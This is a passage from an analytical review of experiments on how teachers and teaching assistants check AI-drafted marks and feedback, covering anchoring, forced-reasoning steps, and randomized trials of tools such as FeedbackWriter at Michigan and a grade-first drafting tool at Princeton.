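The trainees' improvement was statistically significant (*p* < 0.01), but the experienced teachers' was not (*p* = 0.13). Xiao and colleagues conclude that the AI raised trainees to the level of experts, because the difference between 0.66 and 0.71 was not significant either. But with ten people in one group and five in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The trainees also finished below the AI's 0.73, so on average they would have done better on this measure by copying its scores. The experienced teachers finished above the AI, which suggests that they contributed something beyond its scores.

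Everyone in this experiment marked the essays before seeing the AI's score, so the experiment can't show what happens when the score comes first. It also had no group that looked at the essays a second time without AI, and a second look alone might have improved the marks.

The experienced teachers' marks became more alike after they saw the AI's scores. Xiao and colleagues count this as a benefit, but anchoring would produce the same pattern. If five teachers move towards one suggested score, they will agree more, whether or not the score is right. To tell whether the AI improved their marking or only anchored it, we would need to know how they marked the essays that the AI had scored wrongly, which Xiao and colleagues leave for later work.

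An estimate of how much of an essay was written by AI can affect the mark teachers give it. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to evaluate the same Chinese-language course paper on online education. Before reading it, each teacher saw a made-up report from a tool that claims to detect AI-written text. Some reports put the AI content at 7% and others at 87%. When the report contained no other warnings, teachers who saw 7% gave an average mark of 73.3 out of 100, while those who saw 87% gave 60.6.

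Some of that drop may have been deliberate, since teachers have a reason to give less credit for a paper they think the student didn't write. But ratings of the paper's logical structure also fell, from 4.5 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, and structure doesn't depend on who wrote the paper. The report may have changed how teachers read the text. They may also have marked it down on everything because they disapproved, since their ratings for structure, language and originality moved very closely together. The experiment used only one paper and two extreme percentages, and just 16 of the teachers had used such a tool before.

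### Steps that slow people down

If an early suggestion sways people in this way, a tool could require an extra step before they accept it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea with 199 people who had to replace high-carbohydrate ingredients in meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to click to request it. People who faced these steps, which the researchers called cognitive forcing functions, followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply got a suggestion with an explanation.

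Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chose a design by asking its users might well reject the most effective ones. The added steps most helped people who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. This suggests that the people least inclined to check are also the hardest to help with an extra step.

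The alien puzzle experiment suggests another way to identify who benefits from answering before they see the advice. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who followed a lot of poor advice early in the session tended to keep doing so. Personality tests predicted this only weakly. On hard puzzles under time pressure, heavy followers scored 55% when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when they had to answer first. Other people scored about the same either way but were faster when the advice came with the puzzle. A tool could therefore ask only some users to decide first, based on how they handle a few drafts with known errors. However, this analysis was exploratory, and a school might struggle to explain to staff why some of them get the slower version.

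Answering before seeing the advice helped most when people were hurried, which is also when they had the least time for the extra step. Without timers, people followed 41% of the poor advice when it came with the puzzle and 36% when it came after their first answer, a gap that could be due to chance. With timers, the gap was 15 percentage points, but people who answered first took 14 seconds longer per puzzle.

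Swaroop and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts may pay less attention to advice after they have worked out an answer themselves. A teacher who has already settled on her comments might then ignore an AI draft that mentions something she missed.

Asking for a written reason is another way to slow people down. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tried it with students in a data science course at an American university. The students spent up to 20 minutes writing a short proposal for a data analysis. A language model, GPT-4.1, then gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it. On the researchers' instructions, four of the suggestions were sound and four were flawed:

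- one cited a theory that was invented or misapplied, with fictitious references;
- one recommended an irrelevant source of data;
- one misinterpreted what a possible result would mean;
- one proposed a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

The main comparison involved 129 students. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and the other also had to write a brief reason each time. Students who only clicked accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, while those who gave reasons accepted 41%. Acceptance was lower for all four types of flaw. Students who gave reasons still accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

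Tao and colleagues also had a group of 62 students who could accept all eight suggestions at once, and about 32% did. Among students who had to click on each suggestion separately, 31% still accepted all eight. With written reasons, the share was 16%, although the difference from the students who only clicked fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). These results suggest that replacing bulk approval with draft-by-draft approval in marking tools may achieve little on its own.

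Many of the reasons students gave were poor. Those who accepted flawed suggestions often wrote something like "worth adding" or repeated the suggestion's stated benefits. Some rejected several suggestions with the same comment, "Not really necessary". Only 14 of the students who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it was factually wrong, while 24 objected that it contradicted their hypothesis or was unrelated to it. Of those 24, 18 gave no other reason. They made the right decision, but they might reject a sound suggestion on the same grounds.

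It's not clear why writing reasons helped. It takes time, and perhaps any pause would have worked as well. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that some suggestions were bad, but Tao and colleagues point out that general suspicion should have made them reject more of the sound suggestions too, which didn't happen. They also worry that the step mainly helps students who already know the subject, since spotting an invented theory takes relevant knowledge or the patience to look it up. They couldn't test this because the students took part anonymously.

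The students' decision times give a rough estimate of how much time the reasons added. Among those who didn't accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was about two minutes without reasons and five minutes with them, so each reason added roughly 22 seconds. With reasons, the average student accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion, which means about three extra minutes per flaw avoided. But half of the suggestions were flawed. If only 5% had been flawed and nothing else had changed, avoiding one flaw would have taken about half an hour.

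A teacher with 140 essays and four AI-written comments on each would need nearly three and a half hours to give a reason for every comment, which is most of her weekly marking time. A tool could instead prompt her for reasons on a small random sample of comments, or only on comments about the argument, where errors are more likely.

Teachers might also respond differently from these students. A student knows what she meant in her own proposal, while a teacher has to work it out from the page. But a history teacher knows much more about 1914 than her students do, so she would need less time to see that a comment about it was wrong. No experiment seems to have tested written reasons with teachers checking feedback for someone else.

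### Explanations, highlighting and confidence scores

An explanation can make advice more convincing without making it easier to check. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw only an AI's prediction with people who also saw an explanation written by a language model. The explanations made people rely on the predictions more but did not make their decisions more accurate. A follow-up analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw no explanation.

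In the version with the most persuasive explanations, people took much longer to respond but did no better. Reading time may therefore be poor evidence of review, because a teacher who spends a minute on a draft may have spent it reading the tool's justification for its comment instead of the student's essay.

Explanations can help if they give people something to weigh. In 2024 Si and colleagues asked people to judge whether factual claims were true, using either search results or a language model's explanations. With the explanations, people were faster than with search results and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. They did this less when the explanations included arguments both for and against the claim, although they still did no better than with search results. A feedback tool could likewise include the case against its own comment,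 and the history teacher might then see that the praise for chronology depends on the invasion of Belgium coming first.

Even a reason that is true and easy to check can support the wrong decision. In the alien puzzles, the AI justified its recommendation by naming a symptom. When it recommended a medicine that was merely acceptable, people could confirm that the medicine would work without noticing that another was better. Similarly, when a comment correctly quotes a clumsy sentence, the teacher might agree that it's clumsy and not check whether the essay has a more serious problem.

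Highlighting directs people's attention, but it also affects what they expect to find. For half of their teachers, Du and colleagues put four sentences of the paper in red and added a note to the report that these sentences needed a manual check. The sentences were conventional but had no obvious errors. When the report put the AI content at 7%, the highlighting lowered the average mark only from 73.3 to 71.9, which could be chance. When the report put it at 87%, the highlighting lowered the mark from 60.6 to 51.6. Teachers who already had a reason to be suspicious apparently took ordinary sentences as confirmation.

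The colour and the wording always appeared together, so we can't tell which mattered. The result suggests a risk in having a tool point teachers to doubtful passages. If a feedback tool highlights two paragraphs because the events may be out of order, the teacher is more likely to look at them, but she may also find fault with them when they are sound. Neutral wording, such as a question about the order of events, might reduce this risk, though the experiment did not test that.

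Confidence scores should help if they are low for the drafts most likely to be wrong. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the AI's scores agreed better with teachers' marks when its confidence was higher. On essays where its confidence was below 0.2, experienced teachers reached a kappa of 0.68 and trainees 0.57, compared with 0.55 for the part of the system that handled such essays. These results support using confidence to choose which essays teachers check, but trainees did only very slightly better than the system, so it matters who does the checking.

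The experienced teachers rated the confidence scores 4.8 out of 5 for helpfulness, slightly above the explanations (4.7) and the suggested marks (4.6). But they saw all three together, so their ratings can't show whether the confidence scores helped them catch errors. The scores came from a component that calculated a probability for each possible mark. A chatbot's stated confidence in a comment may be much less reliable, and teachers can't easily tell whether it is.

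### What short experiments leave out

These experiments were short, lasting minutes or covering 50 short essays at most. The Greek schoolteachers marked one exercise and the university teachers marked one paper. Nobody had time to get used to a tool that was nearly always right, or to work through a full week's marking.

Errors were also far more common than they should be in a working tool. The suggested marks in the Greek experiment were all wrong, half of the suggestions to the data science students were wrong, and 40% of the recommendations in the alien puzzles were wrong if merely acceptable ones count as errors. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so participants may have been more alert than teachers would be after a term of good drafts. The differences between groups are therefore more useful than the raw percentages, but they may also change when most drafts are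 good.

Participants in these experiments had little at stake. Swaroop and colleagues paid them $7, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each group. Goulas and colleagues gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey. Higher stakes can change how people use advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that when money depended on their answers, people were more willing to say that they didn't know, and in one experiment they asked for AI advice much less often. A teacher who has to face the student, and perhaps a parent, may be more careful than she was in an online survey, but she also has less time.

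Two registered experiments with teachers may fill some of the gaps. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* has a planned sample of 1,500 teachers, who choose grades in short marking scenarios under one of three conditions. *Teacher Biases and AI*, with registered dates from January to July 2026, compares marks from teachers who have access to no AI, an untrained AI or a trained AI. The group without AI sees no suggested mark, so it provides a comparison that the Greek experiment lacked.

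## A randomized trial of a tool that leaves the comment boxes empty

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested AI drafts under more realistic conditions, in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. Between January and April 2025, 354 students wrote two essays each, and 11 teaching assistants commented on the first drafts and graded the final ones. Each assistant used FeedbackWriter, a tool built on the language model GPT-4o, for one essay and a similar screen without AI suggestions for the other. The researchers randomly chose which assistants used the tool first.

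The essays tested economics more than writing skill. In the first essay, students analysed either a minimum price for almond milk or a tax on water for farming. The rubric had about 35 criteria, such as explaining that buyers and sellers both bear the burden of a tax.

These assistants were better placed to review AI drafts than most teachers. All had earned an A or A+ in the course and completed a semester of training in giving feedback, and they met weekly to agree on how to apply the rubric. Each had about 32 students, compared with 140 for the teacher in the earlier example.

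### How interviews shaped the screen

FeedbackWriter's design grew out of an earlier study in the same course, *Exploring LLM-Generated Feedback for Economics Essays* (Lu, Mahesh and colleagues, 2025). In 20 one-hour sessions in autumn 2024, five assistants thought aloud as they graded essays as usual and then compared their comments with AI comments on the same essays. Most of the tool's features respond to a difficulty that came up in those sessions.

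Assistants worked through the rubric one criterion at a time, and for each they had to search the essay for the relevant sentences. FeedbackWriter first uses a model to find these sentences, then highlights them in the essay. Clicking a comment box scrolls the essay to its sentences, and clicking a sentence scrolls to its box. Assistants had also complained about moving between three or four browser tabs, so the tool shows the essay, the criterion and the suggested comments on one screen.

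The second difficulty was that assistants interpreted the criteria differently. One criterion required "a thoughtful and well-reasoned solution". One assistant expected an explanation of why the solution would work, while another accepted a solution that the student had merely named. In FeedbackWriter, the model assesses whether the essay meets each criterion, and a coloured checkbox shows the result. An assistant who disagrees can reverse the result with one click, which also changes the suggested comment from praise to a hint about what is missing, or the other way round.

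Assistants also found it hard to write questions that led students towards an answer without giving it away. To save time, they often reused instructor-approved but rather general comments from earlier semesters. FeedbackWriter shows one of these past comments next to the AI draft. For an essay about insulin, for example, the AI drafted a question about what would happen if insulin were priced at its marginal cost. An assistant without the AI told a student with the same problem to consider the solutions discussed in class.

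Finally, almost all the assistants said they wanted to read the essay and judge it themselves before seeing the AI's view, because they worried about relying on it too much. FeedbackWriter's comment boxes therefore start empty. An assistant can insert the AI draft or the past comment, edit either one, ask for a new AI draft, or write her own. If she does nothing, the student gets no comment on that criterion.

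Unlike the comment boxes, the judgments are already filled in when the assistant opens the essay. The model's verdict stands unless she reverses it. The interviewed assistants had wanted to judge first, but the tool doesn't require this. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that withholds its drafts until the assistant has finished grading.

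### Better revisions, but no clear gain in learning

Students improved their essays more when their assistant had used the tool. Their average score rose from 47% on the first draft to 69% on the final one, compared with a rise from 50% to 67% without the tool. Lu and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first draft and for differences between students, assistants and essays, and estimated that the tool added five percentage points to the final score, or about two of the 35 criteria.

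They also express the effect as *d* = 0.50, or half a standard deviation, and compare it to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. The raw average scores on the final drafts differed by only two points. Most of the benefit appears only after adjusting for the tool group's weaker first drafts.

One likely reason for the improvement is that students got more feedback. On first drafts of the first essay, assistants with the tool gave 10.5 comments on average, compared with 6.6 without it. On the second essay, the averages were 15.1 and 7.5. Comments written with the tool were also more likely to give the student something specific to do next (89% compared with 76%), according to ratings by another language model.

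Students did not clearly learn more economics with the tool. On an optional quiz the day after the final draft was due, they averaged 59% with it and 56% without it, and the adjusted difference was close to zero (*p* = 0.31). Lu and colleagues suggest that revising one essay gives students too little practice with each idea. Their adjustment also holds the quality of the final draft constant, so it may hide learning that came from revising better, though the unadjusted difference of three points is small too.

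The revision scores also have a weakness, because GPT-4o scored the drafts using the same procedure that produced the judgments in FeedbackWriter. Lu and colleagues used the model because the assistants' own marks varied a lot and the first-draft marks were only provisional. However, students in one group received comments based on the model's interpretation of the rubric and then had their revisions scored using that same interpretation. If the model wrongly marked a criterion as missing, a student could raise her score by adding words that led the model to mark it as met, without improving the economics.

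Lu and colleagues point out that students wrote the essays themselves and that the AI comments avoided giving answers. That makes it less likely that GPT-4o was favouring its own writing, but doesn't rule out a shared misreading of the rubric. Scores from human graders who didn't know which students had AI-assisted feedback would settle the question.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the AI. FeedbackWriter gave every criterion its own box, and assistants said the boxes worked as a checklist. Without the tool, they had the same rubric in a separate spreadsheet. A screen with 35 labelled boxes and no AI might also have led them to comment on more of the rubric.

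### What assistants changed and what they left alone

The assistants used FeedbackWriter on 703 essays and 24,853 criteria. The tool offered an AI draft for each criterion, and the assistants inserted 3,141 of those drafts, or about one in eight. They also inserted 1,348 past comments. They edited 806 of the drafts and past comments they inserted, or about 18%, and students received the rest unchanged.

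Assistants may have left out good drafts, since a student can't do much with 35 comments and may not need one on a criterion she has already met. But the low share does show that the default affects how many drafts reach students. If the boxes had already contained the AI drafts, an assistant who did nothing would have sent all 35.

Some edits are better evidence of review than an edit rate could be. One student had called two products "substitutes", where the rubric required "substitutes in consumption". The assistant kept the AI draft but added a question about what kind of substitutes they were, so she must have noticed the student's wording. Other assistants added where in the essay the problem occurred, or replaced several narrow comments with one about a basic misunderstanding. But assistants also shortened "marginal benefit" to "MB", which requires no knowledge of the essay.

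Lu and colleagues report that assistants corrected 2,747 of the model's judgments (11.3%) and kept 21,523 (88.7%). They moved a highlight only 11 times and asked for a new AI draft 230 times. How the assistants used each output explains the difference more than its accuracy does. They used the judgments to set scores, so a wrong one could lower a student's mark. A highlight only helped them find the relevant passage, and once they had found it, they had no reason to fix the highlight. They seldom asked for a new draft because fixing the first one by hand was quicker.

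We can therefore learn almost nothing from the 11 corrections about how accurate the highlights were. But they suggest that designers should ask for corrections where the corrections matter to the person making them. A company that relied on teachers' corrections to improve its highlighting would probably get very little data.

When the model made mistakes, it tended to be too strict, and assistants preferred that to an AI that was too lenient. One explained, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something." A strict tool reduces the risk of omission errors because an assistant who sees a criterion marked as missing has a reason to look for it, and can correct the judgment if the student has covered it. Nothing on the screen suggests a problem if the model wrongly marks a criterion as met.

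Strictness still has drawbacks. Each false alarm takes time to check, and if the assistant lets it through, the student may rewrite a sound passage or lose marks. People may also learn to ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. FeedbackWriter isn't the only tool with this problem. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a language model often found real mistakes in students' proofs but penalised them more harshly than human graders did.

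### How closely did they check?

Lu and colleagues write that the assistants "did not accept AI suggestions blindly". The corrections and the more thoughtful edits support this claim. In interviews, the assistants also said they made up their own minds before checking the AI's judgment. But none of this shows how many of the AI's wrong judgments they missed.

The 88.7% doesn't show that assistants agreed with those judgments either, although Michigan Engineering's account of the trial, *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, describes the figure as agreement. The tool recorded when an assistant flipped a judgment but apparently had no separate step for confirming one, so assistants may have kept some judgments without looking at them.

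A separate check gives some idea of how many errors there were to catch. To test the AI scoring, Lu and colleagues had an expert judge 60 randomly chosen essays on all 35 criteria, which took more than 13 hours. The expert disagreed with GPT-4o on 15.4% of the 2,100 judgments. If GPT-4o was wrong equally often in the 703 essays, it made about 3,800 wrong judgments. Even if all 2,747 corrections were right, assistants would have missed more than a quarter of the errors.

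The true number of corrections may be lower. The paper also gives average corrections per essay, which imply a total of about 1,990, or 8% of the judgments. If that total is right, assistants missed nearly half of the errors.

These estimates are rough because the 60 essays were a different sample and some of the expert's disagreements may have been matters of opinion. In the study of proof-based courses, graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other on the quality of students' solutions only 87% of the time. So when an expert disagrees with an AI on 15% of judgments, some of those judgments may not be errors. Still, some wrong judgments probably got through.

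Lu and colleagues also cite the 88.7% as evidence that the AI scoring was sound, but the assistants had already seen the AI's judgments when they kept them. Seeing an AI's suggestions first can raise its measured accuracy. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked online workers to label quotations from community discussions by theme, some with suggestions from GPT-4 and some without. They measured GPT-4's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, treating the workers' majority labels as correct. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who hadn't seen its suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had.

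Assistants with the tool also scored more consistently than those without it. That may mean they applied the rubric better, and some said a disagreement with the AI had made them think harder about a criterion. But anchoring could also explain the consistency, as in the Beijing essay experiment.

### Clearer criteria, fewer corrections

Assistants corrected far fewer judgments on the second assignment than on the first.

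| Drafts | Judgments corrected per essay | AI drafts inserted per essay | Past comments inserted per essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assignment, first draft | 4.74 | 3.63 | 2.79 |
| First assignment, final draft | 4.38 | 4.17 | 0.07 |
| Second assignment, first draft | 0.67 | 7.69 | 4.91 |
| Second assignment, final draft | 0.77 | 2.00 | 0.08 |

The two groups of assistants swapped between assignments, so those who used the tool for the second assignment had worked without it on the first. Getting used to the tool therefore doesn't explain the drop. Within each assignment, the same people used the tool twice, and the number of corrections hardly changed.

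Lu and colleagues credit clearer criteria, which they say made the model's judgments more accurate. The instructors also found the second rubric more straightforward and better broken down. But the second group of assistants may have been less inclined to correct the AI. They used the tool differently, inserting 3.68 AI-written comments of praise per first draft, compared with 0.14 in the first group. With only five or six people in each group, a few people's habits could make a large difference.

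The number of corrections can't tell us which explanation is right, but the expert's check helps a little. It covered 30 essays from each assignment, so if *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the shares of judgments that the expert disagreed with on the first and second assignments,

(*w*₁ + *w*₂) ÷ 2 = 15.4%

Assistants corrected about 13% of the model's judgments on the first assignment and 2% on the second. If the model was wrong on 2% in the second assignment, it must have been wrong on nearly 29% in the first, more than twice the share assistants corrected. If it was wrong on 13% in the first, it must have been wrong on nearly 18% in the second, far more than the 2% they corrected. Assistants therefore missed many errors on at least one assignment, unless the expert's sample was unusual or many of the disagreements were matters of opinion. Separate results for the 30 essays from each assignment would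 show which.

Clearer criteria probably help people review AI drafts, whatever caused the drop. Before the trial, the researchers and instructors rewrote criteria that were clear to assistants who knew the course but not clear enough for the model. For example, "Perform a thorough welfare analysis" became an instruction to explain why deadweight loss (the value lost when a market produces the wrong amount) exists and to mention that it is large in this case. Other changes listed acceptable alternatives or specified which part of the essay a criterion applied to.

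In the cost model, a precise criterion lowers both the chance of an error and the effort of checking for one. For the history essay, "clear chronology" might become "places Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia before Germany's invasion of Belgium". The AI would then be more likely to detect the reversed events, and the teacher could check its judgment by reading two highlighted sentences.

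It should also help graders agree. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for judging AI output, describes a study in which experts refined rubrics that a language model had drafted. People who used the shared rubrics agreed with each other significantly more. They could still all make the same mistake if the rubric left out something important.

Precise criteria can also be too rigid. In the 2024 interviews, assistants said they had seen the AI reject answers that expressed the right idea in different words. Under one criterion, students had to explain why people harmed by pollution had no say in the market, but some had written about harm to animals or the environment, so the criterion made no sense for their essays. Lu and colleagues say that FeedbackWriter may be less suitable for work without an agreed structure, such as writing that depends on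 style or narrative. For those assignments, improving the rubric can't make checking much easier.

Even a good rubric needs changes once real answers come in, and *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) notes that human graders revise theirs when unexpected answers appear. Revising a rubric while marking can be hard. In *iRULER* (2026), which tested a tool for writing and refining rubrics, one participant said that thinking about the rubric and the essay at once felt like "my brain was splitting in two". A teacher might find it easier to mark a few essays, fix the criteria that caused trouble and then run the tool on the rest.

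Lu and colleagues recommend using disagreements between graders and the AI to find criteria that need revising. This is sensible while graders check closely. If they stop, a badly worded criterion will produce few corrections and appear to work well.

### Would filled boxes have made a difference?

The trial can't show whether the empty boxes helped, because every assistant with AI suggestions had empty boxes and the comparison group had no suggestions. Two assistants said they liked that the tool adopted nothing by default, but they hadn't tried a version that adopted suggestions by default.

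One study gives some reason to expect that teachers would have accepted more comments unchanged if the tool had filled the boxes. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studied people writing with an AI whose suggestions appeared automatically in their text. Some didn't feel they were choosing to include a suggestion, and one said, "For me, suggestions are more like a default."

The nearest comparison is the labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. Some workers saw no AI suggestions, some saw the AI's suggested labels as a list and had to select them, and others saw them already highlighted among the answers. All five workers who labelled a quotation agreed with the AI's labels 8% of the time without suggestions, 28% with the less influential of two kinds of list, and 38% with highlighted suggestions. Most of the increase came from showing the suggestions, and highlighting them in advance seems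 to have added a little more. But the researchers tested the 38% only against the group without suggestions, so the difference between the list and the highlighting may be due to chance.

Agreement with an AI doesn't always depend so heavily on seeing its answers. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people labelled the emotions in short texts. They agreed with the AI only slightly less often when they couldn't see its labels, although they took about 50% longer. Hiding the AI's output may have a different effect on essay comments, since a teacher can reword a comment in many ways, while a label is either right or wrong for the text.

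FeedbackWriter also made assistants insert comments one at a time. Tao and colleagues say most commercial AI writing tools let people accept all suggestions at once. To separate the effects of the empty box and the extra clicks, a trial would need to give one group empty boxes and another group filled boxes to approve one at a time. It would also need to count the errors that reached students. Otherwise, fewer AI comments could mean only that assistants found inserting them a nuisance.

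### Where the time went

Assistants took about as long to grade with the tool as without it. Several had expected it to save time or felt that it did, and one said the work was "much quicker with the AI". With the tool, they wrote an average of 286 words of feedback per essay, compared with 157 without it, so each comment took less time.

Lu and colleagues say that assistants spent much of the time checking suggestions one by one and editing them. This review is the most obvious place to save time, but it also makes the tool safe to use. They acknowledge that sending AI feedback straight to students would be more attractive if saving time were the priority, but they see the 11.3% of judgments that assistants corrected as a reason for caution. The trial can't show how much students gained from the checking because no group received AI feedback without human review. According to Michigan Engineering,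 the team is now looking at whether AI help with routine tasks could give assistants more time for office hours and one-to-one support.

The researchers also discuss the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people supervising an automated system lose track of what it is doing and struggle to step in when it fails. Assistants using FeedbackWriter have to do something for every comment they send, but they can leave all 35 judgments as they are and still write any comments they want. Lu and colleagues argue that clear criteria make it easier to check the AI and correct it selectively.

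They also suggest showing how often graders have kept the AI's judgments on each criterion, so that assistants can concentrate on the less reliable ones. But that rate would depend on the same checking it is meant to guide. Asking assistants to judge a few essays each week with the AI's judgments hidden would give a more reliable figure.

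## A randomized trial that shows the AI draft only after grading

In the Michigan trial, assistants could see the AI's judgments as soon as they opened an essay. Mahinpei and colleagues instead tried a tool that hid its drafts until the assistant had finished grading. The tool drafted comments but not marks. In an upper-level machine learning course at Princeton in autumn 2025, eleven teaching assistants (seven graduate students and four undergraduates) graded 2,828 homework answers from 88 students.

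Written comments were optional in this course, and assistants had rarely given any. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether drafts would lead to more comments, not whether assistants would catch the AI's mistakes. But they also recorded what assistants did with each draft, which gives some evidence about how assistants reviewed them.

### Grade first, then see the draft

Assistants graded as usual in Gradescope, an online marking platform, using the instructors' rubric. A browser extension added a "Done Grading" button. When assistants clicked it, a message showed whether an AI draft was available. If so, they could send it unchanged, edit it, ignore it or write their own comment. If they did nothing, the student got a grade but no comment.

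A short survey then asked whether the teacher had given feedback. If she had seen a draft, it also asked whether she had used it, how useful it was on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether she would reconsider the grade.

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the drafts from the question, the instructor's solution, the rubric and the student's answer. The researchers told it to write two or three sentences on an answer with mistakes and one sentence on an answer without any. They chose this model after five former assistants ranked drafts from four models, along with the option of writing from scratch, on 15 past answers. Writing from scratch came last, and the four models' scores were too close to show which was best.

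The course instructors and some former assistants worried that assistants would rely on the AI too much, so the instructors asked to separate grading from commenting. Each assistant settled the grade before seeing the AI draft, so the draft couldn't influence it. The model wasn't given the grade either, so when its draft pointed out a mistake the assistant had missed, it was an independent second opinion.

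Showing the AI draft only after grading protects the grade from the draft's influence more than it protects the comment. The assistant had to choose a grade before seeing the draft, but she did not have to decide what to tell the student. A draft about a minor slip could still distract her from a more serious misunderstanding.

Grading first also makes a draft easier to check. The assistant has just read the answer and compared it with the rubric, so she can often judge a two-sentence comment from memory.

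### Comparing answers to the same question

For each homework, the researchers split the students at random into two groups. Assistants saw drafts only for group A's answers on the first question and only for group B's on the second, and the groups kept alternating after that.

One assistant graded all the answers to a given question, so the researchers could compare answers with and without drafts that had the same grader, rubric and question. They estimated

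outcome = *α* + *β* × *T* + error

where *T* is 1 if the assistant saw a draft and 0 if she didn't. Each question has its own *α*, which absorbs everything its answers have in common, such as a difficult problem or a grader who seldom comments. *β* is the average effect of showing a draft.

The drawback is that the same person handled answers with and without drafts. Several assistants said they sometimes saved a useful draft and adapted it for other students who had made a similar mistake, possibly including students in the comparison group. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that this would make the drafts' effect look smaller than it was. Assistants who knew that about half of the answers would come with a draft may also have put less effort into commenting on the rest, which would make the effect look larger.

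The survey may also have had an effect. Answers in both groups came with a question about whether the assistant had given feedback, which reminded her to give some. But only the answers with drafts came with further questions about the draft, which gave her a reason to look at it.

### More comments, of similar quality

Assistants commented on 21.7% of answers without a draft and 32.5% of answers with one, an estimated effect of 10.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 13.0). They commented much more often on answers with mistakes, with or without a draft. Drafts raised the share of answers that got a comment from 65% to 84% for answers with mistakes and from 10% to 17% for answers without mistakes. One assistant thought it was reasonable not to comment on a correct answer, reasoning that students with full credit don't read the comments.

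Students also got more text with an AI draft. Counting answers without a comment as zero, the average was 25 characters per answer without a draft and 65 with one, and the estimated effect was 39.8 characters. Among answers with a comment, the average works out to roughly 116 characters without a draft and 200 with one.

Students rated the comments about equally useful, at 3.47 out of 5 without an AI draft and 3.48 with one. These ratings cover only comments that students received and chose to rate. Experts compared 105 matched pairs of comments without knowing which group each comment came from, and preferred the one from the draft group in 65 pairs.

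So the extra comments don't seem to have lowered the quality. But neither comparison shows how well the assistants checked the drafts, because the researchers didn't plant any errors and there may have been few bad drafts to catch.

### Second thoughts about the grade

After seeing the draft, assistants said they would have given a lower grade in 3.9% of cases, or about 55 of 1,410. One said that a draft had "multiple times" picked up errors she had missed, and that she went back and found the answer was wrong. Another compared the drafts to an attention check that caught minor points in long answers that looked correct overall.

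Assistants reported these second thoughts themselves, and a persuasive draft could also lead someone to abandon a fair grade. Regrading the 55 answers independently would show how often the draft was right. But these cases are visible only because assistants committed to a grade before seeing the draft.

The trial can't show whether hiding the drafts made the grades more accurate, because no group saw them before grading. It also can't show whether having a backup made assistants less careful. They learned whether a draft was available only after they had graded the answer, so any extra carelessness would have affected both groups equally. The assistant who described the attention check did say it helped when "I get lazy with grading".

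### Copying or adapting?

Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that assistants adapted the drafts instead of copying them. Their main evidence is the overlap between each draft and the comment that the student received, which they measured with a score called ROUGE-L F1. It uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. If that series has *L* words,

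score = 2 × *L* ÷ (words in the draft + words in the final comment)

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. If an assistant deletes 17 words from a 30-word draft and adds nothing, the score is about 0.60. It is also 0.60 if she replaces 12 of the 30 words.

The average score of 0.60 may overstate how much assistants edited the drafts they used, because the researchers calculated it for nearly all comments on answers with drafts, including those where the assistant said she hadn't used the draft. Assistants reported using the draft in 54% of the comments they sent. If the other comments had little in common with the drafts, the ones that did use a draft must have stayed very close to it. For example, average scores of 0.87 for comments that used the draft and 0.27 for the rest would give an overall average of about 0.60. Replacing four words in a thirty-word draft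 would give a score of 0.87.

In interviews, some assistants described making real edits. One said of the drafts, which the assistants called templates, "I really cut down on the templates a lot." The average doesn't show how common this was. The share of drafts sent unchanged would be more useful, although sending a draft unchanged is less worrying here than with most tools, because the assistant had just graded the answer.

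The timing data roughly show how long assistants looked at drafts they didn't use. When assistants sent no comment, they took about six seconds to start the survey after clicking "Done Grading" if there was a draft, and a little under three seconds if there wasn't. These figures are calculated from the reported averages, and some times are missing. Three extra seconds is enough to read a one-sentence draft and dismiss it, but not to go back to a long answer and look for a mistake.

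### Graduate and undergraduate assistants

Graduate assistants seemed to use the drafts more and change them less, yet they rated the drafts lower. This apparent contradiction arises mostly because the researchers reported use as a share of comments sent, and graduate assistants sent far fewer comments.

| | Graduate assistants | Undergraduate assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a comment, no draft shown | 8% | 38% |
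| Answers with a comment, draft shown | 20% | 47% |
| Share of comments that used the draft | 82% | 41% |
| Share of all drafts shown that were used | 16% | 19% |
| Average overlap between draft and comment | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Average rating of the drafts (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 3.25 |

The fourth row, calculated from the reported percentages and sample sizes, shows that graduate assistants used a slightly smaller share of the drafts they saw than undergraduates did. Their figure in the row above is 82% because they wrote few comments of their own. The undergraduates used about as many drafts and also wrote about 180 comments without them.

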